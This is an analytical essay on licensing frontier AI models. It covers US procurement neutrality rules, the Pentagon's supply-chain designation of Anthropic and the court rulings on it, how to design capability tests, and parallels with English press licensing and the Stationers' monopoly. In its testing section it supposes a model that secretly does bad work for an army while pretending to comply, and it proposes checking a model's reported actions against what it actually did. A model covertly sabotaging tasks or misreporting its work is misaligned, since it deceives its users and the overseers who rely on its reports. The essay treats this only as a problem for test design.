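Since July 2025, a model's opinions have been a condition of selling it to the US federal government, though no US law makes them a condition of release. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that its developer should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user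 asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it gives no example from the political right. A vendor could reasonably conclude that officials would look harder for left-wing bias than for right-wing bias.

The principles have since become part of routine federal contracting. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a clause for AI contracts. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of it, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued the clause around the end of September 2026. Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). In October the Defense Department issued guidance on the two principles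 to its own buyers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

A purchasing rule is much milder than a licence, since a company that fails it can still sell to everyone else. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. But frontier models are expensive to train, and a company may prefer to make its only model comply rather than maintain a separate one for officials. Within four months of the order, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published measurements of political bias in their models. Both had worked on the subject before, so the timing is weak evidence that the order prompted them. Adjustments made in advance to satisfy a rule are hard to detect because, from outside, they look the same as ordinary product work.

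CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, has already scored what models say about politics. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked it to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. In September 2025, in an evaluation that also covered security and technical ability, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models it tested alongside them. CAISI could not stop anyone from releasing or downloading DeepSeek, and Americans may well want to know about a foreign model's propaganda. But CAISI also tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it needed only an instruction from the White House to start testing their political statements as well.

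### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sold Claude to the Defense Department on terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

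The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the label under each law in a separate court, and the courts disagreed.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and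 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

Lin did not believe officials feared sabotage. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. The day after the formal designation, the official who had written the memorandum emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that a deal was "very close". The government later worked with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor, but not that it could punish a vendor for criticising the department.

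The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had refused in April to suspend the designation under the second law. In its order, quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the court accepted that Anthropic might lose a lot of money but gave weight to the military's need not to depend on "an unwanted vendor" during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority took seriously the possibility that an over-constrained model could shut down in the middle of an operation.

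The judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". The second law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it, or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that manipulation needs no bad motive, so a company that openly limits what its product will do can be a security risk. According to the opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the neighbouring words limit the law to deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

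CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the ruling turned a protection against foreign spying into a possible means of coercing suppliers. That seems a fair description of the ruling's reach, whether or not the result was right. The court read the word "otherwise" in a law that names sabotage to cover an honest contract term.

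On free speech, the D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported more AI regulation. Lin considered different speech, Anthropic's public criticism of the department during the negotiations. The memorandum contained direct complaints about that criticism, so her finding on motive looks stronger. But Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a reasonable point for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin discounted the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

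Neither ruling is likely to be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

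The dispute was about purchasing, and the department wanted fewer restrictions on Claude's use, not different opinions from Claude. It is relevant to licensing because officials resorted to trust as their justification. Once an official may judge whether a company is trustworthy, the company's criticism of that official becomes evidence, and two courts reviewing the same events can disagree about whether the speech or the conduct mattered. A release test based on whether the government trusted the developer would have the same defect.

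### The fear of trading release for content

The Center for American Progress finds it "easy to imagine" the administration secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release. It also imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Anthropic's account of Fable's return to the market mentions a classifier against one hacking technique and some security commitments, but nothing about politics.

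That is some evidence against the fear, though the secrecy of the American framework weakens it. Companies under pressure may also prefer not to disclose the pressure. When the White House presented its accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Cooperation can be quicker and better informed than regulation, but when officials make a request in a friendly meeting, there is no written refusal that a company can challenge or a journalist can read.

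The documented American cases are a political standard for government purchases, a political evaluation with no legal force, and penalties that one court found to be retaliation for speech. Nobody has documented an official holding back a model because of the opinions in its output, but these cases make that more plausible because they show an administration willing to judge both models' output and what their makers say.

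### Testing what a model can do

Supporters of licensing can reasonably reply that a test of listed capabilities, such as breaking into a simulated network, need not involve a model's opinions.

This can be made into a check on the test itself. Take two models, m and m′, that differ only in the opinions they express. A test T is safe in this respect if

T(m) = T(m′)

for every such pair. An auditor could try this by training two copies of a model to take opposite political positions, confirming that they are equally good at ordinary tasks, and giving both to the examiner. If one passes and the other fails, the examiner is measuring something other than capability. The hacking test should pass this check easily. China's political questions would fail it, because changing the model's opinions is the most direct way to change the score.

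A safety test can measure how persuasive a model is without taking sides. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and measured how much those people's views changed. An examiner could have a model argue both sides of each issue and average the results. If two copies of a model held different views but argued equally well regardless of them, they would get the same score.

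But the licence would then hold back a model for being good at arguing, and listeners can reject an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. That is a real problem, though rebuttal can partly address it. It seems better to leave persuasion out of a release test. OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked in its safety framework and left it to its usage rules. If experiments showed that a model could change most people's minds about almost anything, that model would no longer be much like a pamphlet, and a legislature could reconsider.

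The most direct way to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons is to give some novices the model and others only ordinary reference material, set both groups harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, and count how many in each group succeed. This measures how much the model helps, regardless of any opinions it expresses about biology. But the test is slow and expensive, so an agency will be tempted to give the model a list of questions and grade its answers instead.

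Opinions could enter the test through the list. Whether governments should fund research that makes viruses more transmissible and whether the Covid-19 pandemic began in a laboratory are both questions about dangerous biology, but answering them doesn't help anyone make a weapon. If examiners reward a model for refusing whole subjects, companies will teach it to refuse these questions too. Examiners should therefore mark answers only on whether they help someone complete a dangerous step. A second set of questions, all harmless, could identify models that refuse too much. China's 5% limit on wrongful refusals is a useful idea, although its list of questions would have to change completely.

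The agency can't publish every test question, because companies would train their models to pass and attackers might learn from the questions. It can publish which capability it is testing, how it marks the answers and what the threshold is, and let independent reviewers with security clearance see the questions.

A model should not fail a safety test for calling the president a liar, because that is not a dangerous capability. A model that disapproves of a war and secretly does bad work for the army is a harder case. In the California case, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude in advance to reflect the company's own moral judgments. A test for loss of human control has to look for this kind of behaviour, so the examiner comes closer to judging the model's values than in a hacking test.

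The examiner can still test conduct by giving the model tasks and comparing what it did with what it reported doing. If a model openly refuses a task, the user knows and can find another supplier. If it pretends to comply, it deceives the user, whether the task came from an army or a peace group. Henderson's reading of the procurement law preserves this distinction between open refusal and deception, but the majority's reading does not. A licensing statute should state the distinction expressly, and the examiner should use tasks from across the political spectrum.

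### What keeps the test narrow

The most valuable protection is a closed list of capabilities that only the legislature can extend. A catch-all phrase defeats much of the purpose of a careful list, as "otherwise manipulate" did in the D.C. Circuit and "good Manners" did in the licenser's certificate of 1637. The statute must also limit what counts as evidence. If an examiner may consider only whether the model completed specified tasks, neither a rude answer about a minister nor an unfriendly interview with the company's chief executive can affect the result.

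Even with a narrow test, an official can still delay a model for other reasons. Requiring officials to decide by a short deadline and give written reasons limits this, and courts can enforce both requirements. Keeping the testers separate from officials who buy AI systems or have public quarrels with the companies that make them would also help.

Supporters mention published thresholds more than any other protection, but China's example shows that they are not enough on their own. China's pass marks are exact and public, yet they grade political answers. The American order of June 2026 is nearly the opposite, since it covers only hacking and its tests are classified. The American arrangement would be easier to repair, because Congress could keep the subject and make the procedure public. But a closed list of test subjects in one statute would achieve little if officials could still use a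 broader power, as the Commerce Department did with Fable, to hold back a model that had passed.

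## Monopoly in the book trade and in AI

A licensing system could let a few companies dominate a market even if it ignored the opinions being expressed. England's system concentrated the book trade through rules about who could print and who owned each title, and most of those rules applied to harmless almanacs as well as seditious pamphlets. Nobody proposes a guild for AI companies, but critics still expect licensing to favour the largest ones.

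### The bargain of 1557

The charter gave 97 named stationers and their successors near-exclusive printing rights. It also let the Company's officers search any printer's or bookseller's premises in the country and seize books that broke a statute or proclamation. On the traditional account, Queen Mary granted the stationers their monopoly in exchange for policing the press.

The scholar Harry Ransom, whom Deazley quotes, thought the charter was straightforward. Its preamble contains a complaint about "seditious and heretical books rhymes and treatises" and a promise of a suitable remedy, and Ransom took the Company to be that remedy. L. R. Patterson, a historian of copyright, also thought Mary wanted an effective agency for censorship, whoever had first suggested the charter.

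John Feather, Cyndia Clegg and David Loades read the charter as an ordinary trade privilege. Feather calls it a "perfectly regular transaction" that the stationers probably started themselves. Clegg describes it as a relationship of property, in which the Crown gave an economic benefit in return for loyalty. In Loades's view, the Crown treated printing here much like any other trade.

Several facts support them. The stationers petitioned for years against foreign competition, until in 1534 Parliament stopped foreigners from selling books retail and banned the import of books bound abroad. They asked for a charter in 1542, but Henry VIII turned them down. Mary issued another proclamation against heretical books a year after granting the charter, so she evidently did not think the Company had solved the problem. Elizabeth then confirmed the charter in almost the same words, including a reference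 to the "sound catholic doctrine of Holy Mother Church", while she was making England Protestant again. It would be strange for her to do this if the charter were meant to suppress Protestant books. Harvey adds that the charter gave the Company no power to supervise the content of books, though the right to seize anything that broke a proclamation comes fairly close.

But the privilege was not entirely ordinary. By London custom, a member of one company could usually practise the trade of another, and before 1557 Haberdashers, Grocers, Salters and Drapers had all printed books. The charter shut them out. *The Stationers' Company and Constraints on English Printing*, a chapter on the early book trade, suggests that rivalry with these companies probably caused the bid of 1542 to fail. It also suggests that Mary's government, overwhelmed by heretical books, may have seen the old petition as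 a way to hand over a job it could not do. This middle view seems the most plausible, because the charter could offer both the protection the stationers wanted and the order Mary wanted.

The stationers later used the government's fears more deliberately. In October 1584 the Company allowed its wardens to spend money on obtaining an Act, or any other good authority, to protect its interests. On 4 May 1586 it told the Privy Council that heresy, treason and sedition would spread if everyone could print, and that limiting printing to "onlie knowne men" would remove the danger. According to Deazley, this was the first time the stationers had presented themselves as guardians of the press. Star Chamber's decree, issued seven weeks later, gave them much of what they wanted.

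In April 1643, after the decree of 1637 had lapsed, the Stationers petitioned Parliament for both press regulation and property in their titles. Parliament restored licensing in June. *Commentary on the Humble Remonstrance of the Company of Stationers 1643* (Deazley, 2008) covers the petition.

### Who owned the titles

A member could sell his perpetual right to a title in the Register or leave it in his will. Authors did not belong to the Company, so they could not hold the right. They could sell a manuscript once and had no claim on later editions. Members had to take their disputes to the Company's Court of Assistants before any other court, so senior stationers, who were the main owners in the trade, decided who owned what.

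The Company had a reasonable argument for some protection. In its 1586 petition, it pointed out that the first printer pays the author and bears other costs, while a second printer gets the text free and can undersell him. Without protection, it said, nobody would print new books. This argument justifies an exclusive right that lasts long enough to recover the cost of a new book, but not a perpetual right, least of all one in the works of classical authors, a monopoly that John Locke attacked in the 1690s.

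Royal patents covered the best-selling books. In 1577 no more than ten stationers controlled the most profitable titles, in a city with nearly 200 printers. John Jugge, the Queen's Printer, held the rights to Bibles and official documents, Richard Tottell to law books, and John Day to the ABC and the catechism. William Byrd held the patent for music books and ruled paper. Francis Flower, a gentleman with no connection to printing, held the patent for the Latin grammar and rented it out for £100 a year.

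Printers without patents said that they and their families faced ruin and that readers overpaid for badly printed books. When Flower sued Robert Bourne for printing the grammar, Bourne answered in February 1586 that there was "almost no liberty lefte for printinge but for ballettes and toyes". He asked for a trial at common law on whether such patents were legal, but never got one because the decree of June 1586 reaffirmed the patents.

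The monopoly looks much weaker if we count presses rather than titles. By Harvey's figures, 23 printing houses owned 53 presses in May 1583, and six patentees owned 38 per cent of the presses, or about 20. That is uneven, but many trades are more concentrated. A printer who owned a press could still have the rights to almost nothing worth printing. A count of licensed AI companies could mislead in the same way if only a few of them had access to the best models or enough computing power.

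John Wolfe, who led the attack on the patents, was a member of the Fishmongers' Company. He pirated Day's ABC and insisted that "it was lawful for all men to print all lawfull bookes", whatever the Queen commanded. The authorities imprisoned him in 1582. The Stationers' Company then admitted him as a member and gave him a share in Day's patent, and he acknowledged his error. Within a few years he complained in Star Chamber that others were infringing a patent in which he had a share, and he later helped the Stationers' Company search for secret presses.

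In January 1584 the patentees also gave up a list of titles for the relief of the Company's poor. The patents led indirectly to the English Stock, a joint-stock venture in which members of the Company held shares in profitable titles such as almanacs and psalters. Harvey says that it was meant to benefit poor printers but instead enriched the Company and made it more powerful. Yet the Stationers were still among London's poorer companies in 1692, which suggests that a fairly small group of members took most of the gains.

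### Who could print, and where

The 1586 decree stopped anyone from setting up a new press until the number of printers had fallen. When the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London decided that the country needed another printer, senior members of the Stationers' Company chose the candidate, their own future competitor, and presented him to the High Commission for approval.

Star Chamber first set the limit of twenty master printers in 1615, after the master printers complained that there were too many presses and sought to protect their investments. Harvey uses this to argue that the limit was protectionist, and that historians who treat it as a government scheme to silence the press have misread it. The court's 1637 decree repeated the limit with much more concern for sedition, so the same rule could serve both protectionism and censorship.

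Journeymen, who had finished their training but worked for wages, also lost out. In 1613, fifty-four of them petitioned against masters who kept two or three times the permitted number of apprentices. There were only twenty places for master printers, so most journeymen had little hope of ever running a press. The 1637 decree ordered masters to employ any journeyman who was out of work, even if they didn't need him, because unemployed printers were turning to secret printing. The limit on masters had probably helped create that problem.

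Besides paying higher prices, readers had fewer places to buy books. The 1637 decree barred haberdashers, ironmongers and other shopkeepers from selling Bibles, almanacs or any other books unless they had served a seven-year apprenticeship in the book trade. It also banned importing books in English, so a reader who disliked a London edition could not lawfully buy a better one from Amsterdam.

At first, towns outside London lost their presses mainly through competition. According to *World Book Heritage 39a Press Control* (2020), the Company used London's economic dominance to ease out provincial printers, whose presses disappeared in the 1520s. The 1586 decree then banned presses outside London and the two university towns, so a town that had lost its press decades earlier could not get another when trade improved. York did not get permission for a press until 1662.

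### The printers' revolt

By the seventeenth century the sharpest conflict was between the Company's printers and its booksellers. In 1642 printers complained to Parliament that nearly all the men who helped run the Company were booksellers who knew nothing about printing, according to the Folger Library's description of their petition, *To the right honorable, the knights, citizens, and burgesses*. The same grievance led to an attempt in November 1660 to form a separate company of printers. It failed, and Deazley notes that the Act of 1662 confirmed both the patents and the rights in the Register.

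The printers' fullest statement of their case came a year later, in *A Brief Discourse Concerning Printing and Printers*, a 1663 pamphlet published for "a Society of Printers". It says that those who governed the Company included hardly one printer for every ten others. The booksellers had bought up nearly all the valuable titles, and because they kept the Register, printers could hardly get their own copies entered. It also complains that the booksellers had used the Company's money to set up a printing house, which took work from the printers they were supposed to protect. Since booksellers were the printers' customers, the pamphlet argues, letting them govern printers was as unreasonable as letting "the Buyer have the Rule of the Seller".

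This is a partisan account, but it contains a good argument about enforcement. Only a printer could search a printing house properly, and the booksellers admitted this by taking printers with them on searches. But if printers found anything illegal, the booksellers got the credit and perhaps new privileges, which they would use to keep the printers subordinate. Printers therefore had good reason to search badly. The pamphlet's solution was to let printers alone supervise printing, which would have given authority to the people who understood the work but also let them investigate themselves.

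Printers also wanted the trade restricted. *The London Printers Lamentation, or, the Press oppressed, and overprest*, from about 1660, complains that London had more than sixty printing houses and asks for a return to the limit of twenty. It says so many printers were short of work that booksellers could make them print treasonable books by threatening to withhold lawful ones. Roger L'Estrange, Charles II's press controller, agreed that printers without enough work were "forced to play the knaves in corners, or want bread". Child's *Decline of the Stationers' Company, 1660–1780*, which quotes him, counts sixty or seventy master printers in 1660 but only thirty-five eight years later, and puts part of the drop down to the plague and the Great Fire.

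Both complaints depend on the assumption that the amount of lawful work was fixed. Poor printers would have had more work if a few owners had not held the exclusive rights to print Bibles, almanacs and schoolbooks. But the printers preferred to reduce the number of printers, as long as they could stay in the trade themselves.

### Capture and the developers' proposals

Economists have a general explanation for this behaviour. George Stigler concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit", and Dickinson applies this conclusion to AI. Mancur Olson had earlier explained how a small group can win against a much larger one. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and three companies share the money. Each company gains about $33 million a year, which pays for a lot of lobbying, while each customer has little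 reason to spend time fighting over $1.

Stigler's conclusion is too sweeping as a prediction about every licence. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health occupations. But they also cite studies in which the quality of care improved after states began licensing previously unregulated health work. A licence can protect both the public and its holders, so evidence that an industry wanted one doesn't settle whether it was a good idea.

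OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for AI licensing in Senate testimony in May 2023. Microsoft proposed licences for large models and the data centres that run them. Later that year Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license sophisticated general-purpose models. Lyons (2026) writes in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that Altman's request surprised economists less than it surprised most people. Lyons, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, does not doubt that Altman was sincere about safety. But he quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition".

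By 2026 the companies were asking for different things. Anthropic wanted mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases, whereas the September accord between the White House and six companies was voluntary. Altman's complaint about the limited launch of GPT-5.6 is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI simply welcomes government checks before release. But a company that prefers rules it can plan around to requests it can't predict might also complain.

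Anthropic's position is also hard to infer from its interests. After the sudden suspension of Fable and Mythos, the company would probably prefer a law with published criteria, even if it didn't hold back competitors. But mandatory audits would still cost a small rival a larger share of its money than they would cost Anthropic.

Even if everyone acts in good faith, a licence could favour the leading companies through its fixed costs, their help in writing the rules, early access for chosen partners, or officials' need for company expertise.

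### A fixed cost for unequal companies

Lyons argues that established companies can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than startups can, but gives no figures. A simple example shows how large the difference might be. If approval costs F per model and a company spends S a year on AI development, the burden of one approval is

F / S

Suppose F is $20 million, which covers tests, security checks, lawyers and staff. A law might exempt any company that spends less than $500 million a year. These numbers are invented.

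| Developer | Yearly spending | Burden without an exemption | Burden with an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Growing challenger | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Small entrant | $50 million | 40% | 0% |

The small entrant probably never starts without the exemption. The exemption lets it pay nothing but leaves the heaviest burden on the challenger, and a company of the challenger's size is the most likely to threaten the leaders soon.

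The exemption also makes it expensive to grow past the threshold. A company that raises its spending from $490 million to $510 million pays $20 million for the extra research and another $20 million for approval. It may stay below the threshold or sell itself to a larger company that has already paid for lawyers and testers.

Charging every company 0.2% of its spending would remove this jump. The frontier developer would still pay $20 million, the challenger would pay $1.2 million and the entrant $100,000. But the fees would raise only $21.3 million of the $60 million needed to examine the three models, so taxpayers or the largest companies would have to pay the rest. That may be a fair price for keeping the market open, since the public benefits from the tests.

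A lenient rule about updates could do more for competition than a cheaper initial test. Guha and colleagues ask how substantial a change must be before a developer has to apply again, because even a small update can change what a model does. If each company in the example made five changes a year that needed full approval, the frontier developer's burden would rise to 1%, the challenger's to about 17% and the unexempted entrant's to 200%.

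Delay also hurts small entrants more than large companies. An entrant with one product and $50 million of yearly spending spends about $4 million during a 30-day review, while it has nothing new to sell. A large company also loses sales of its new model, but it can keep selling the old one.

Medicine is the usual example of how licensing can limit competition. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug or biological treatment to market at $985 million. That figure covers all research and development, so we can't tell from it how much of the cost comes from the approval system. The US Food and Drug Administration, which runs that system, had also approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022. These devices are easier to test than a frontier model because they do much narrower jobs, but their number suggests that requiring approval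 before sale does not always close a market.

### Rules and expertise from the regulated companies

People from leading AI companies helped write the 2023 licensing proposal, and Anthropic and its partners began drafting the scale for judging jailbreaks. Some company involvement is unavoidable, because these companies employ many of the people who understand the subject. The risk is that the rules will simply describe what the leading companies already do. For example, a rule might require a large internal security department when a small developer could get the same protection by renting secure computers.

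Lyons makes the related point that companies have to standardise their products to satisfy a licence, which leaves them fewer ways to compete. This matters less for a narrow test of hacking ability than for a general certificate of safety, because under a narrow test companies can still differ on price, speed and almost everything else customers notice.

Officials who lack expertise have the problem that *A Brief Discourse* described. They need insiders to tell them where to look, and the insiders have their own reasons to look carefully or carelessly. Guha and colleagues doubt that the US government can easily hire, train and keep the technical staff a licensing agency would need. In the meantime, companies supply the missing expertise. Anthropic's promise of staff and computing power for joint research with the government probably improves that research, but it also gives officials a reason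 to stay on good terms with a company they may have to stop. An agency with its own testers, or with money to pay independent ones, could accept such help without depending on it.

The history of the book trade also suggests caution when competitors report on each other. The Stationers searched their rivals' shops, and Harvey argues that when they helped the Crown find illegal books, they were often after printers who had ignored the Company's own rules. The suspension of Fable followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which develops AI and belongs to Anthropic's partner programme. Amazon may well have acted in good faith, and companies should report dangerous flaws wherever they find them. But someone independent should reproduce one company's finding before it is used to halt another's sales.

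### How far AI differs from the book trade

Supporters of licensing can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that frontier AI is already concentrated because training the best models costs so much. If a training run costs $1 billion, a $20 million approval adds 2%, and a company that can't afford the approval couldn't have afforded the model either. None of the main proposals gives anyone an exclusive right to build a kind of model, whereas Tottell's patent gave him the exclusive right to print law books. China's approval system, whatever its other faults, had registered hundreds of services by the end of 2025.

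A licence need not protect incumbents, because it can be required of only the largest companies. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a licence for dominant platforms, which their bill defined by their number of users and their sales. Guha and colleagues point out that such a licence would miss dangerous newcomers. They give the example of OpenAI, which was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT.

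The reply is weaker where it relies on existing concentration. London dominated English printing before the law confined the trade there, and the law then made it much harder for that to change. AI could follow the same course if training becomes cheaper. Guha and colleagues report that smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. An approval process costing $20 million would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would double the cost of a $20 million run. Legislators would then have to revisit the approval cost, and the companies it protected would have a reason to oppose any change.

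### Early access as a privilege

The reply fails most clearly when the government chooses who may use a model before everyone else. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, identifies this arrangement as the Gold Eagle programme. It covers the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak.

Suppose that a leading developer releases a new model every three months and that chosen partners get each one 30 days early. Those partners would have a better model than their competitors for 120 days a year, about a third of the time. A security company among them can find flaws sooner and build products around the model before its rivals have seen it. The June order permits a longer partners' stage, which would increase the advantage. Exempting small AI developers from the licence would not help a small security company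 that was not chosen as a partner.

This looks more like a royal patent than anything else in American AI policy does. Officials give a commercial advantage to particular companies, without published criteria or an open application process. It is milder than a patent, because many companies can share the advantage and it ends when the public gets the model. It also has a serious purpose, since hospitals and power companies may need time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. But that purpose doesn't explain why officials should put one software company on the list and leave out its competitor.

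Private companies can also favour some firms over others. Lyons praises Project Glasswing as an example of responsible development without a government mandate, but its partners included Amazon and Google, which had little need of the help. Still, a company that Anthropic rejected could ask OpenAI instead, whereas if officials approve both companies' partner lists, a company they distrust may be unable to get access from either.

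Congress could limit the favouritism by requiring public criteria for early access, based on what a company protects, such as a hospital network or widely used software. It could also open the list to anyone who meets the criteria, publish the names and set a date when early access ends. These rules would make companies freer to criticise. John Wolfe stopped attacking the patents once he had a share in one, and a company that hopes to join a discretionary list has a similar reason to keep quiet.

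## Enforcement against secret presses and open-weight models

A licensing rule works only if somebody can find the people who ignore it. In England that meant searching printing houses, often at night, to see what was on the press. An AI regulator would have to track data centres and downloads, and some of the models it most wanted to stop would come from other countries.

### Searches, warrants and informers

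The Star Chamber decrees had left searches to the master and wardens of the Stationers' Company. Under the Licensing Act of 1662, these officers shared the work with royal messengers, who carried a warrant from the King or one of his secretaries of state. Deazley describes the change as a considerable loss for the Company, because the main responsibility for suppressing unlicensed books passed to the Surveyor of the Press, who acted under the secretary of state.

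The secretaries also issued general warrants, which did not name a particular suspect or address and let the messenger decide whom to search. Peers had the most protection from searches, so they could shelter a press more safely than a tradesman could. An earlier licensing bill had failed because the Commons would not exempt peers' houses from searches, and the 1662 Act allowed searches of those houses only with a special warrant from the King or a principal secretary.

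Roger L'Estrange, who became Surveyor in August 1663, used spies inside the Stationers' Company and sometimes went undercover himself, according to Robertson. He proposed that no printing house should have a back door, and in 1668 he surveyed all the printing houses. The King gave coveted posts in the Company to stationers who exposed illegal printing, and the government could threaten to have the Company's charter revoked. In 1678 L'Estrange made the Company punish members who failed to report a secret press. The Company also had to keep a daybook of unlicensed books and their printers, and he could inspect it whenever he liked.

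Officials also tried to control equipment and labour, through the 1637 rules on press-builders and unemployed journeymen. The 1662 Act dropped the rules on type founders but kept the limits on presses and master printers. Locke mocked its detailed provisions for "joiners, carpenters, and smiths". Robertson takes them more seriously, because secret printing required someone to build the press and a worker desperate enough to operate it.

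A few punishments were meant to frighten everyone else. In January 1584 a court condemned the printer William Carter for high treason over a Catholic treatise that the government read as inviting the Queen's ladies to kill her. Before dawn one morning in October 1663, L'Estrange raided John Twyn's printing house and found him printing a book that defended taking up arms against the King. A jury convicted Twyn of treason, and the government had him hanged, drawn and quartered.

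Executions like these were rare. Prison was a more common danger, and officials could hold a suspect for weeks or even years before bringing a charge, so an arrest could ruin a printer without a trial. Thomas Delaune, convicted over a 1684 book in defence of religious nonconformists, died in jail, as did his wife and their two children.

### L'Estrange's record

In July 1664 L'Estrange said that he and his deputies had recently seized more than 31,000 pamphlets from dissenting booksellers. His 1670 figure of more than 600 suppressed titles may be double the true number. He had a reason to exaggerate both figures, because he had to show the government that his office was worth having.

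The figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because it counts copies rather than titles. In one raid, agents of Samuel Mearne, a Company warden, took 1,500 copies of a single book. If that was typical, 31,000 copies would be about 21 titles. By Robertson's figures, British presses produced an average of 992 titles a year between 1662 and 1679. At an assumed 1,000 copies each, that is nearly a million copies, so L'Estrange's haul would be about 3% of one year's output. Losing those copies would still have hurt the dissenting booksellers badly, since they were a small part of the trade.

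The historian Paul Seaward found that the presses printed fewer works in the mid-1660s than at any other time between 1649 and 1684, and he attributes this to L'Estrange's energy. But London had the plague in 1665 and the Great Fire in 1666, which must explain some of the fall.

*Eikon Basilike*, the book published in Charles I's name, is better evidence that enforcement could work. After the 38 English editions of 1649, only four appeared in Britain between 1650 and 1660, all from one devoted royalist, Richard Royston. Demand had probably fallen somewhat, but the drop in editions is very steep. Officials who knew which title to look for could apparently keep it scarce, even though they had failed to stop the first editions.

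Treadwell found that the government brought charges over unlicensed works only when it also thought them seditious, which means that nobody seriously tried to enforce the licensing requirement on the whole trade. Messengers only occasionally seized a book simply because it was unlicensed.

An understaffed AI agency would probably do the same and use a missing licence as an easy charge against developers whose models already worried officials. That would be sensible if the worry came from a test result, but the rule would also give officials a respectable reason to punish a developer they had quarrelled with and leave other unlicensed developers alone.

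### How printers got round the rules

In 1588 and 1589, the best-known secret press of Elizabeth's reign produced the Marprelate tracts, seven satirical attacks on the bishops. The Stationers' officers had destroyed the printer Robert Waldegrave's press in the spring of 1588, less than two years after the strict decree of 1586. By October he was printing the first tract on another press, which his helpers moved by cart from one sympathetic household to another. A second printer, John Hodgkins, later took over and went north. When some of his type spilled out in Warrington, he told onlookers it was lead shot. The authorities caught him near Manchester in August 1589, but six of the tracts were already out, and the seventh appeared within weeks.

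Foreign presses were even harder to police. Henry VIII drew up a list of forbidden books in 1529 because controversial works kept arriving from abroad. The 1662 Act, quoted in Free Speech History's *1662*, banned offensive books printed "in the parts beyond the Seas" as well as at home. But an English messenger could not search a shop in Amsterdam, so the ban depended on what officers found at the ports. A single copy that got past them could be enough to produce a new edition. The treatise for which William Carter was executed had first come out at Douai, in the Low Countries, in 1578, and the exiled Cardinal Allen sent Carter a copy to reprint.

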